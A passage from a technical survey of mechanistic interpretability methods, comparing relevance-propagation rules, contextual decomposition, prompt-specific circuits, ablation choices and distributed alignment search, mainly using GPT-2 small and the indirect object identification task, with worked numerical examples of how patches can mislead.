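The researcher marks the relevant terms as constants in the code and runs an ordinary backward pass. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs.

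The rule for activation functions partly answers the objection about saturation. In the earlier example, where the output equals a up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient misses the effect of setting a to zero. The rule instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is 1/4 when a is 4. Multiplying this by the change of −4 gives −1, the correct change in output. But the rule is exact here only because the replacement is zero. If a falls from 4 to 3, the rule gives a change of −0.25, while the output stays at 1.

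### Why products need a half rule

Transformers often multiply two activations that depend on the same earlier one. For instance, an attention score is a query times a key, and one component can affect both. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem using single numbers instead of vectors.

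Let the input X be 3, the query weight 4 and the key weight 5. The query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero makes the product zero, so the true change is 180. The gradient adds the slope through the query to the slope through the key:

4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120

Multiplying by the change in X gives 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true figure. The first term measures the effect through the query with the key fixed at its full value, and the second measures the effect through the key with the query fixed at its full value, so the estimate counts their joint effect twice. Dividing by two gives the true figure of 180. Edin and colleagues apply this correction to products of queries and keys, products of attention weights and values, and the products inside MLPs that multiply one signal by another.

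Halving is also exact only when the replacement is zero. If X falls to 1 instead, the product falls to 20. The true change is then 160, but the gradient estimate is 240 and the halved estimate is 120.

On the IOI task, Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching generally approximated activation patching more closely than attribution patching did, though it still needs a contrasting prompt. Neel Nanda co-wrote both their paper and, with Heimersheim, the patching guide, which recommends fast approximations to speed up searches in large models. A researcher can favor intervention for some purposes and decomposition for others, and many of the studies here use both.

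### Credit for queries and keys

Holding the attention weights constant leaves out an important part of the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries, but the attention rule passes no relevance to queries. UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' method, also takes the weights from the original run, but it assigns credit to the components that helped produce them.

UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the target logit. When credit reaches an attention head, UNPACK divides it among the positions the head attended to. It then splits each position's credit into three equal parts, for the query, the key and the value, and divides each part among the earlier components in proportion to what they supplied. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the embeddings. The equal three-way split is a convention, since nothing in the model's run determines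 it.

Wang and colleagues had used path patching to find which heads were connected and whether each connection ran through queries, keys or values. Chen and colleagues checked whether UNPACK would recover these connections from 100 ordinary runs of GPT-2 small. For each receiving head, they ranked the earlier heads by credit, leaving out those in the first layer.

| Connection found by path patching | Median rank | Share of cases in which it appeared |
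|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous token heads to induction heads' keys | 3 | 98% |

This is strong agreement for a method that changes nothing in the run. Chen and colleagues also scored how strongly each component influences later ones and compared the scores with ablation results in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96.

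Including the first layer (layer 0) made some of the IOI rankings worse. Its components received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated, and Chen and colleagues suspect that these components act like a constant offset. Even with this method, they had to compare the IOI sentences with matched sentences that had three different names to tell which contributions were specific to the task. Without the repetition, the circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency for layer 0 components barely changed. The researchers conclude that a large contribution doesn't make a component necessary, and that their method should complement interventions.

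A strictly proportional rule also causes trouble when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9, for a total of 1, the rule turns one unit of credit into 10 units and −9 units. Over many layers, a few routes can end up with absurdly large scores. UNPACK prevents this by dividing by at least 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. That sum is 19 here, so the divisor is 15.2 and the shares are about 0.66 and −0.59. These shares are more stable, but they add up to only 0.07 of the original unit, so UNPACK does not conserve credit in such cases.

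### Contextual decomposition

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, a method that carries part of an activation forward through the network, whereas LRP passes a score backward. CD-T splits the output of the head under study into a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ. In the paper's experiments, γ is the head's mean activation over a reference set, and β is its actual activation minus that mean.

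At every later step, CD-T updates the two parts so that they still add up to the activation from the original run. At a linear layer, it transforms each part separately and divides any constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. When two factors are multiplied, it counts only the product of their relevant parts as relevant. If the query of 12 in Edin and colleagues' example has a relevant part of 8 and an irrelevant part of 4, and the key of 15 has a relevant part of 5 and an irrelevant part of 10, CD-T counts 8 × 5 = 40 of the 180 as relevant and the other 140 as irrelevant. Of that 140, 100 comes from multiplying a relevant part by an irrelevant one. The half rule would have split these mixed terms between the factors.

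CD-T splits the attention weights into relevant and irrelevant parts instead of holding them constant. It applies the softmax to the relevant scores alone to get the relevant weights, then subtracts these from the actual weights to get the irrelevant ones. The two parts sum to the actual weights, but the model never computed the relevant weights in its own run; it would have produced them only if the irrelevant scores had been zero. The split can also be misleading, because if the head had no influence on the scores, all the relevant scores would be zero and the softmax would still give every position an equal positive weight.

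To find a circuit, CD-T works backwards from the output. It measures each head's relevance to the heads already found by dividing the size of β by the size of γ at those heads, and adds the most relevant heads. It then removes any head if the circuit performs better without it. Hsu and colleagues measure that performance by ablating everything outside the circuit, so the search itself uses interventions.

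They compared the results with circuits other researchers had found by hand for the IOI task, the greater-than task and a task of completing Python function documentation. The average ROC AUC was 97%, meaning a random head from the known circuit ranked above a random head from outside it about 97% of the time. CD-T took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours. ACDC took only 8 minutes in Ferrando and Voita's comparison, so the speed advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

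The known circuits came from patching, so a high score shows that CD-T can reproduce what patching finds, but not which method is right when they disagree. The circuits found by hand were more faithful than CD-T circuits of the same size. Hsu and colleagues tested only circuits made of attention heads. Their relevance measure ignores whether a contribution helps or hurts, though they see some benefit in this because it helps CD-T find negative name movers.

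### Explaining one prompt at a time

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over many sentences, which can hide differences between sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, uses a single forward pass and needs no patching, contrasting prompt or separately trained model.

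ACC++ explains why a head attended where it did. For a name mover at the final "to" that attends to "Mary", it works as follows:

1. Write the residual stream at "to" as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Split each output along the directions to which the head's query and key matrices respond (the singular vectors of the two matrices' product). Each pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate signal, and together the signals add up to the attention score before the softmax.
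3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight on "Mary".
4. Remove the signals in order of importance, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals are the explanation of the head's attention. ACC++ repeats the search on the key side, then moves to the heads that wrote the signals and explains their attention in the same way.

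The fourth step is a small counterfactual experiment that recalculates only one head's attention, with no response from later components. A signal can therefore be essential to where a head attends even if the final answer doesn't depend on it. To test whether the signals affect the model's performance, Franco and colleagues removed sets of them during the IOI task. The removals often measurably affected performance, although they barely changed the residual stream.

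Working with individual signals produces much smaller circuits than an earlier version of the method. On IOI prompts in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87 and from 7,086 connections to 215. In GPT-2 small, it shrank from 205 components to 85 and from 639 connections to 154.

The circuits also differed between prompts that earlier work had treated as one task. In GPT-2 small they fell into two clear groups, depending on whether "Mary" or "John" came first in the opening clause. When the indirect object came second, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", four heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and one of the name movers used that signal to find it. When the indirect object came first, the same name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Pythia-160M's circuits instead grouped by the wording of the sentence.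 Averaging over all the prompts would show that the same name mover was used in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but not that it found the name in different ways.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groupings. A language model wrote them after reading passages in which each signal was strong, and an automated test checked whether they fitted those passages better than random ones. 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also can't identify the earlier components that caused an MLP to write a signal, only the MLP itself.

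## How far replaced activations depart from natural ones, and when it matters

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly push a network off-distribution, but that this doesn't always invalidate the conclusions.

### Mixing two natural activations

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the pairs of values it produces on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A researcher copies the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second. The patched state is (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Each neuron's value occurs on some ordinary input, but the two values never occur together on one.

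Many patches stay inside the disc. If the source is (u₁, u₂) and the target is (v₁, v₂), the patched point is (u₁, v₂), which lies outside only when u₁² + v₂² is greater than 1. But a researcher who patches enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues proved that patching can also leave any convex region (one without dents or holes) except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. If patching never leaves a region, the region must contain every combination of the values its neurons can take individually. We can build any such combination by starting with an input that gives the first neuron's value, then patching in each other neuron's value from an input that gives it. Every step stays in the region, so the final combination is in it too. A convex region that contains all these combinations is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

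Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, unlike in a box, where each neuron's range is independent of the others. Changing one neuron alone therefore nearly always gives a combination with almost no chance of occurring. By that standard, practically every intervention inside a network is off-distribution, so being off-distribution can't be enough to disqualify a result.

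### Departures in Llama models

Grant and colleagues measured the departures that three popular techniques cause in language models from the Llama family, with seven or eight billion parameters:

- **Mean-difference patching** takes the average activation under one condition, subtracts the average under another, and adds the resulting vector to an activation.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The researcher puts this reconstruction in place of the original.
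- **Distributed alignment search** (DAS) learns a new set of axes for the activations, so that a few of them correspond to one variable in a proposed algorithm. It then patches only those axes.

They compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to travel to form the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three techniques produced distances above this baseline, even on tasks where the patched models reliably gave the intended output. Correct behaviour after a patch therefore does not show that the patched state was natural.

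The result for sparse autoencoders is perhaps the most surprising, because a reconstruction is supposed to match the original activation. Grant and colleagues stress that these measurements show only that the activations depart from natural ones, and don't invalidate the three methods or their findings.

### Departures that change nothing

Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two entries in an activation. Adding 5 to the first entry and subtracting 5 from the second moves the activation a long way, but the sum is the same. In general, a weight matrix W ignores any vector v for which Wv = 0, since

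W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors that W maps to zero. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the computation after a layer. A vector is in the behavioural null space if adding it to any activation in a chosen set leaves the final output unchanged.

A patch can also be harmless when it changes a variable that the network does use. Suppose the later layers respond only to the sign of a variable b, and b tends to be large whenever another variable, a, is large. Copying a small positive b into a run with a large a creates a pair that never occurs on real inputs. But b is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

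Even these cases are harmless only for some claims. In the example with the sum, the patch does not mislead a researcher about the layer's output, but it would badly distort a claim about how much the first entry contributes, because that contribution has risen by 5. Testing whether a direction has no effect requires moving the activation along it, so in that experiment the departure is deliberate. Grant and colleagues conclude that researchers must say what an experiment is supposed to establish before they can list the harmless departures.

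### Departures that activate unused parts

The harmful cases involve units, directions or small circuits that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after a patch. Grant and colleagues call these hidden pathways and built a tiny network to illustrate them. Each of its three hidden units outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network adds the three outputs and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero.

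The example has two natural activations for class A and two for class B. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average A activation and subtracts the average B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
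| B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch works on both B activations. On the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. On the second, it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A. A researcher who looked only at the output would count the patch as a success and might conclude that the network normally tells A from B along this direction. Someone who only wanted to push the network towards A could use the vector regardless of which unit it acts through.

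Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural A activations. When they do so here, the network no longer outputs A, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural activations caused the original effect. The test is less decisive than it looks because the nearest point is the average of the two A activations, which doesn't occur naturally either, and the network fails to classify it as A.

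The intervention gives a misleading answer, and using gradients instead doesn't help. In the first B case, all three units are off, so the gradient is zero in every direction and attribution patching would predict no effect from a change of any size.

A patch can even reproduce exactly the answer that a hypothesis predicts. Another of their examples uses four entries and classifies inputs by the sign of

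y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only the other two entries matter. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which switches y to −1, the source's class. In an interchange intervention, this would count as evidence that h₂ carries the class. Grant and colleagues concede that exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network. The same kind of error can arise more realistically in learned subspaces, through directions that are dormant on ordinary inputs.

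Other effects appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the three-unit network by adding a third class, C, whose score is the output of unit 3, plus a number supplied by the context, minus 1. B now has a fixed score of 0.25. On natural inputs unit 3 outputs 0, so C wins only if the context number is above 1.25. After the patch on the first B activation, unit 3 outputs 0.5, and C wins once the number exceeds 0.75. An experiment in which the number stayed below 0.75 would miss the problem. Ruling out such changes would mean testing every possible context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying a variety of contexts and reporting any departure outside the null space.

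### Detecting and reducing harmful departures

Grant and colleagues propose a rough test for whether a patched activation's departure from natural ones is harmless. The test fits a flat surface through the natural activations closest to the patched one, isolates the part of the patched activation that lies off that surface, and adds that part to many other natural activations. If the output barely changes, the departure counts as harmless. The test can miss effects that occur only in untested contexts.

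*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a simpler check into a software library for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The check measures how far a patched activation is from natural ones, relative to how much the natural ones vary in each direction. When the distance is large, the library labels the patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But patching an important component should also produce a large effect, so the label doesn't show whether the finding is real or an artefact. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation, and the label is better used as a reason to run a second experiment.

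It may be easier to avoid unnatural states than to sort them afterwards. DAS normally trains its axes only to make patches produce the predicted output, whether or not the patched activations look natural. Grant and colleagues added a second training loss that pulls patched activations toward natural ones. For each patch, they collected natural activations in which the algorithm's variables had the values the patch should create, and used these, or their average, as a target. The loss is half the squared distance between the patched activation and the target, minus half their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match.

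In the seven-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. Another version of the loss applies only to the axes being patched. On simulated activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, it reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions to 0.007, from 0.032 with the ordinary loss. Accuracy on classes left out of training was 99.7% with the ordinary loss and 99.9% with the new one.

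Accuracy was so high in both cases that the benefit of the smaller distance isn't obvious. Grant and colleagues therefore learned the axes on one group of classes and tested them on another group with different spacing. The new loss gave better results. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation.

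This is some reason to prefer natural patches even when an unnatural one seems to work, though the evidence comes from a small classifier on simulated data. The loss penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones. It helps only when the researcher has axes to choose, so someone who replaces the whole output of an attention head has nothing to train with it.

### Missing information and false information

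Li and Janson think "off-distribution" is too imprecise a description of what can go wrong. They distinguish deletion, the loss of needed information, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. The false information may conflict with what other components carry, or it may make the model treat the input as a different one.

The distinction can matter a lot, as it does in the IOI circuit. Without the S-inhibition heads' information, the model should be roughly indifferent between "Mary" and "John", with a logit difference near zero. When Wang and colleagues reversed both of the heads' signals, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, almost twice the drop expected from removing the information.

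Spoofing can occur even when the resulting state is natural. A head's output from another sentence can be consistent with everything else in the network and still indicate the wrong name. Conversely, a very strange activation inserts no false information if later components respond to it as they would to the original. A measure of distance from natural activations would miss the spoofing in the first case and wrongly flag it in the second.

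### The least damaging replacement

Li and Janson measure the effect of deletion alone by asking how well the model could have done without the component. They call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the current input, as in zero, mean and resample ablation. Adding Gaussian noise isn't total because some of the original signal remains, and neither is using a matched counterfactual, because the counterfactual shares most of its words with the input.

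Optimal ablation fixes the component at the constant that does the least damage. Let g(a) be the average loss over the task's inputs when the component always has the value a, where the loss is the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions. Then

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

No total ablation can have a smaller average loss than g(a*). A total ablation draws its replacement A from some distribution, independently of the input, so the average loss when A = a is g(a). The overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which A is constant. The argument fails for matched counterfactuals, because their replacement depends on the input and may preserve useful information about it.

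Suppose a component outputs 1 on three quarters of inputs and 5 on the rest, and the model's final output is that same number. If the loss is the squared error, the best constant replacement is the mean, 2, which gives an average loss of 3. Replacing the component's output with zero gives a loss of 7, and using its value on another random input gives 6. None of these replacements carries information about the current input, so the additional losses of 4 and 3 come from a poor choice of replacement. In a nonlinear network, the mean generally isn't the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and search for a better vector by gradient descent.

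"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares ablation methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For each component, it divides the effect of optimal ablation by the effect of another method. It also checks how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from a matched counterfactual, which here is the same sentence with random, distinct names.

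| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median) | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the activation with a different constant instead of zero avoided about 89% of the effect of zero ablation, without restoring any information about the input. The figures for resample and mean ablation were 82% and 67%. Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable effect to spoofing.

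That reading is a little generous for zero ablation. Zero ablation also removes the constant offset that led Wang and colleagues to prefer means, and an optimised constant can restore it. Removing the offset loses no information about the particular sentence, so it counts as spoofing under Li and Janson's definition, but "the model was missing something it always has" seems a better description than "the model received false information". Mean ablation keeps the average output in place, so the 33.0% is more convincing. It still implies that two thirds of the typical effect has nothing to do with information about the input.

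Matched counterfactuals and optimised constants rank components in much the same order, even though one method uses a carefully edited sentence and the other an optimised vector that no sentence need produce. This agreement also counts in favour of both methods. Researchers who can write a good matched prompt probably lose little by skipping the optimisation. The optimised constant is more useful for behaviours with no obvious matched prompt.

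### Circuits under different replacements

The choice of replacement matters even more for circuits, because testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it at once. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of 1,000 connections. With optimal constants replacing everything outside the circuit, the remaining loss was 32% lower than with matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. A circuit that looks inadequate under resample ablation may therefore be performing most of the computation for the task.

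Li and Janson also compared their automatic search with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made one. Under the other ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson trust the hand-made circuit because it came from a detailed study of the mechanism, so they infer that the other methods exaggerate its faults. Someone who doubted the circuit could conclude from the same numbers that optimal ablation understates them.

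### What an optimised constant can hide

The constant is optimised only to keep the final predictions close to the original ones, regardless of how the network produces them. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimised constant may draw on mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, particularly if several routes lead to the same answer. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. The eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit cast some doubt on that argument. If one constant brings in the backups more effectively than another, the optimisation will favour it, and the ablated component will look less important than it was in the original run.

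Ablating a component by replacing its output with the best constant also misses components whose output doesn't vary across the task. Suppose a head contributes the same vector on every IOI sentence, perhaps one that raises the logits of all names. The best constant is that vector, so ablating the head has no effect. Mean ablation has the same limitation. This is fine if the goal is to find which components distinguish one IOI sentence from another, but it is a serious problem if the goal is to find everything the model needs for the task.

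Some spoofing can also remain. If a component always carries strong, exact information, every possible value may point to some particular input, leaving no neutral constant. For example, a head that outputs either "the first name" or "the second name" might have no setting that later components treat as carrying no information about which name it is. Finally, the search places no limit on how unnatural the constant can be. Optimal ablation guarantees a small loss, but the hidden pathways in Grant and colleagues' examples can be present even when the loss is small.

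### The evidence on Gaussian noise

Adding noise is the clearest example of an intervention that researchers used widely before anyone compared it with the alternatives. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the words naming a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. They reported that factual recall was concentrated in early and middle MLP layers.

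Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. When they added noise with three times the standard deviation of the word embeddings, the effect of restoring a few MLP layers together peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", the peak almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

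Spoofing is only one possible explanation. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while noise damages that too, so restoring an MLP layer could repair more after noise. Zhang and Nanda stop short of calling the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with swapped words than with noise.

Zhang and Nanda's results on the IOI task are harder to explain by deletion. When they added noise to the second "John", patching made one of the duplicate token heads appear to hurt performance, which never happened when they swapped the name instead. The head is in the first layer, so it takes its input directly from the noisy embeddings, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely vanished. Together with the name movers' scattered attention under noise, this suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism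 before they could measure it. They recommend swapping words wherever a suitable pair exists.

Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimised constant in GPT-2 XL. They removed the subject, restored five neighbouring attention layers at the last word, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The best group of layers recovered 20.2% with noise and 42.6% with the constant, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and only 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore distinguished the layers that mattered much more clearly. Part of the higher peak is expected, because Li and Janson trained the constants to make restoration work as well as possible, but recovery in the middle layers fell despite the same training.

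### Training networks on altered states

If the trouble is that a network has never run with a component ablated, one remedy is to ablate components during training. Dropout, a standard technique, sets random activations to zero while a network learns. Later layers can then learn to treat zero as an absence of information, so that zero ablation afterwards measures deletion with little or no spoofing.

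Li and Janson accept the logic but see two drawbacks. Retraining produces a different network, so the results can't explain the original one. Dropout also encourages redundancy, since a network that loses random parts does better if several components can do the same job. Importance is then spread over many components and removing any single one has less effect, which makes the network harder to understand even though the measurements are more accurate.

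Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the idea much further. They argue that the usual tools explain "a model that was never trained to make the explanation itself a valid interface". Their company, Guide Labs, trained the eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B with interpretability as one of the training goals. The model learns by restoring text in which a mask replaces some of the tokens. Each training text gets a masking level between 0 and 1, and each token is masked independently with that probability.

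To test how much a word matters to Steerling-8B, a researcher can replace it with the mask, which appeared in the model's training. Independent masking also avoids the problem with the disc. Any combination of present and missing words can occur in training, so the masking patterns form the equivalent of a box, and removing one more word never leads outside it. Long texts have too many combinations for training to cover them all, but it excludes none in principle.

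The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size, which used two to 16 times as much compute. Its other main addition, a layer that expresses the final activations partly through human-readable concepts, accounts for 4% of the parameters. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of compute, Madsen and colleagues found that the performance penalty for adding this layer was small and did not grow with scale.

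Training with masked words makes missing words natural for Steerling-8B, but not missing attention heads or MLPs. A researcher who ablates one of its heads must still choose whether to replace the head's output with zeros, means or optimised constants, as with GPT-2. To change that, training would also have to mask internal components, which would again raise the concern about the redundancy that Li and Janson expect from dropout.

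## Patches that work through pathways the network does not normally use

Grant and colleagues built tiny networks to show that a patch can work through a hidden pathway that is idle on natural inputs. Researchers have reported the same effect in trained language models, using patches they found by optimisation, which keeps whatever produces the predicted output.

### Learning which direction to patch

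Patching a whole attention head or MLP copies everything in it. But a network may represent a concept as a direction in an activation, spread over many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. Let v be a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation on v is their dot product, which measures how far the activation extends along v. A patch from a source activation s into a base activation b replaces only that projection:

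patched activation = b + (v · s − v · b) v

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds v by gradient descent. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts v until the patched network gives the output that the researcher's algorithm predicts. A variable may need several directions, and the researcher has to choose how many. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to learn this number instead.

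### An example with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Unit 1 is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in normal runs but would affect the output if something activated it. In normal runs, only unit 3 carries the input's effect to the output.

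Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, or (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5

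The output is again 5, although unit 3 still has its base value. The difference between the inputs comes from unit 1, and the patch turns it into a change in unit 2, which the output depends on. Patching unit 1 alone or unit 2 alone leaves the output at 1. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1), a departure of the kind Grant and colleagues call pernicious rather than harmless.

### The MLP between the heads

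Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) and the name movers, which read their position signal from layer 9 onward. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in this MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Each direction was meant to encode only which of the two names comes first. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause, and tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had left out of training. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

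| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly raised the logit difference, but patching one direction inside it reduced the difference by 46.7%. A researcher who saw only the second result would probably conclude that the MLP helps pass on the position signal.

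The disconnected part of a direction is its component in the null space of the matrix that follows. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on the rest of the network. The residual stream has no strictly disconnected part, so there the researchers used the component that the three name movers' query matrices map to zero.

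They propose several tests for the illusion:

- **Remove the disconnected part and patch along the rest.** The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% in the MLP, but only from 140.7% to 127.5% in the residual stream.
- **Compare how ordinary inputs vary along the two parts.** In the MLP, the disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did.
- **Measure what the component writes.** The MLP's output normally depended only weakly on name order along the direction that steers the name movers. After the patch, it depended on it strongly.
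- **Find out which components write to the direction.** In the residual stream, only the S-inhibition heads' contributions to the learned direction differed between the two name orders, as the known circuit predicts.

They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original patch, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network rather than on anything it has learned.

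Makelov and colleagues expect patches that work through normally unused pathways to be common. Suppose one attention head sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, and an unrelated MLP lies between them. The MLP reads the stream, so some direction in its neurons will vary with the signal. Its output matrix can write almost any vector to the stream, so another direction in its neurons could produce the signal if activated. Patching along the sum of these two directions works. Makelov and colleagues recommend learning directions in the residual stream instead, because everything at that token position has to pass through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch.

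Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also showed that a permanent edit to the MLP's weights can have nearly the same effect as such a patch. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it.

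### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such effects can occur but regard them as discoveries about how the network represents information, not as illusions. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the peer-reviewed version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

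The reply's main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the small network, unit 3 has direction (0, 0, 1). The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so unit 3's direction splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. Unit 3 would therefore count as illusory by this test, even though it alone carries the input to the output.

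That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it, and they expect rescaling to make the drop larger. In fact, the rescaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so unit 3 passes. But the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, because its connected part points along (0, 2, 1) too. A single output number depends on only one direction, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It can in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

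The reply's broader point still holds after this correction. Natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part, and finding such a part isn't enough to reject the direction.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still chooses the right name.

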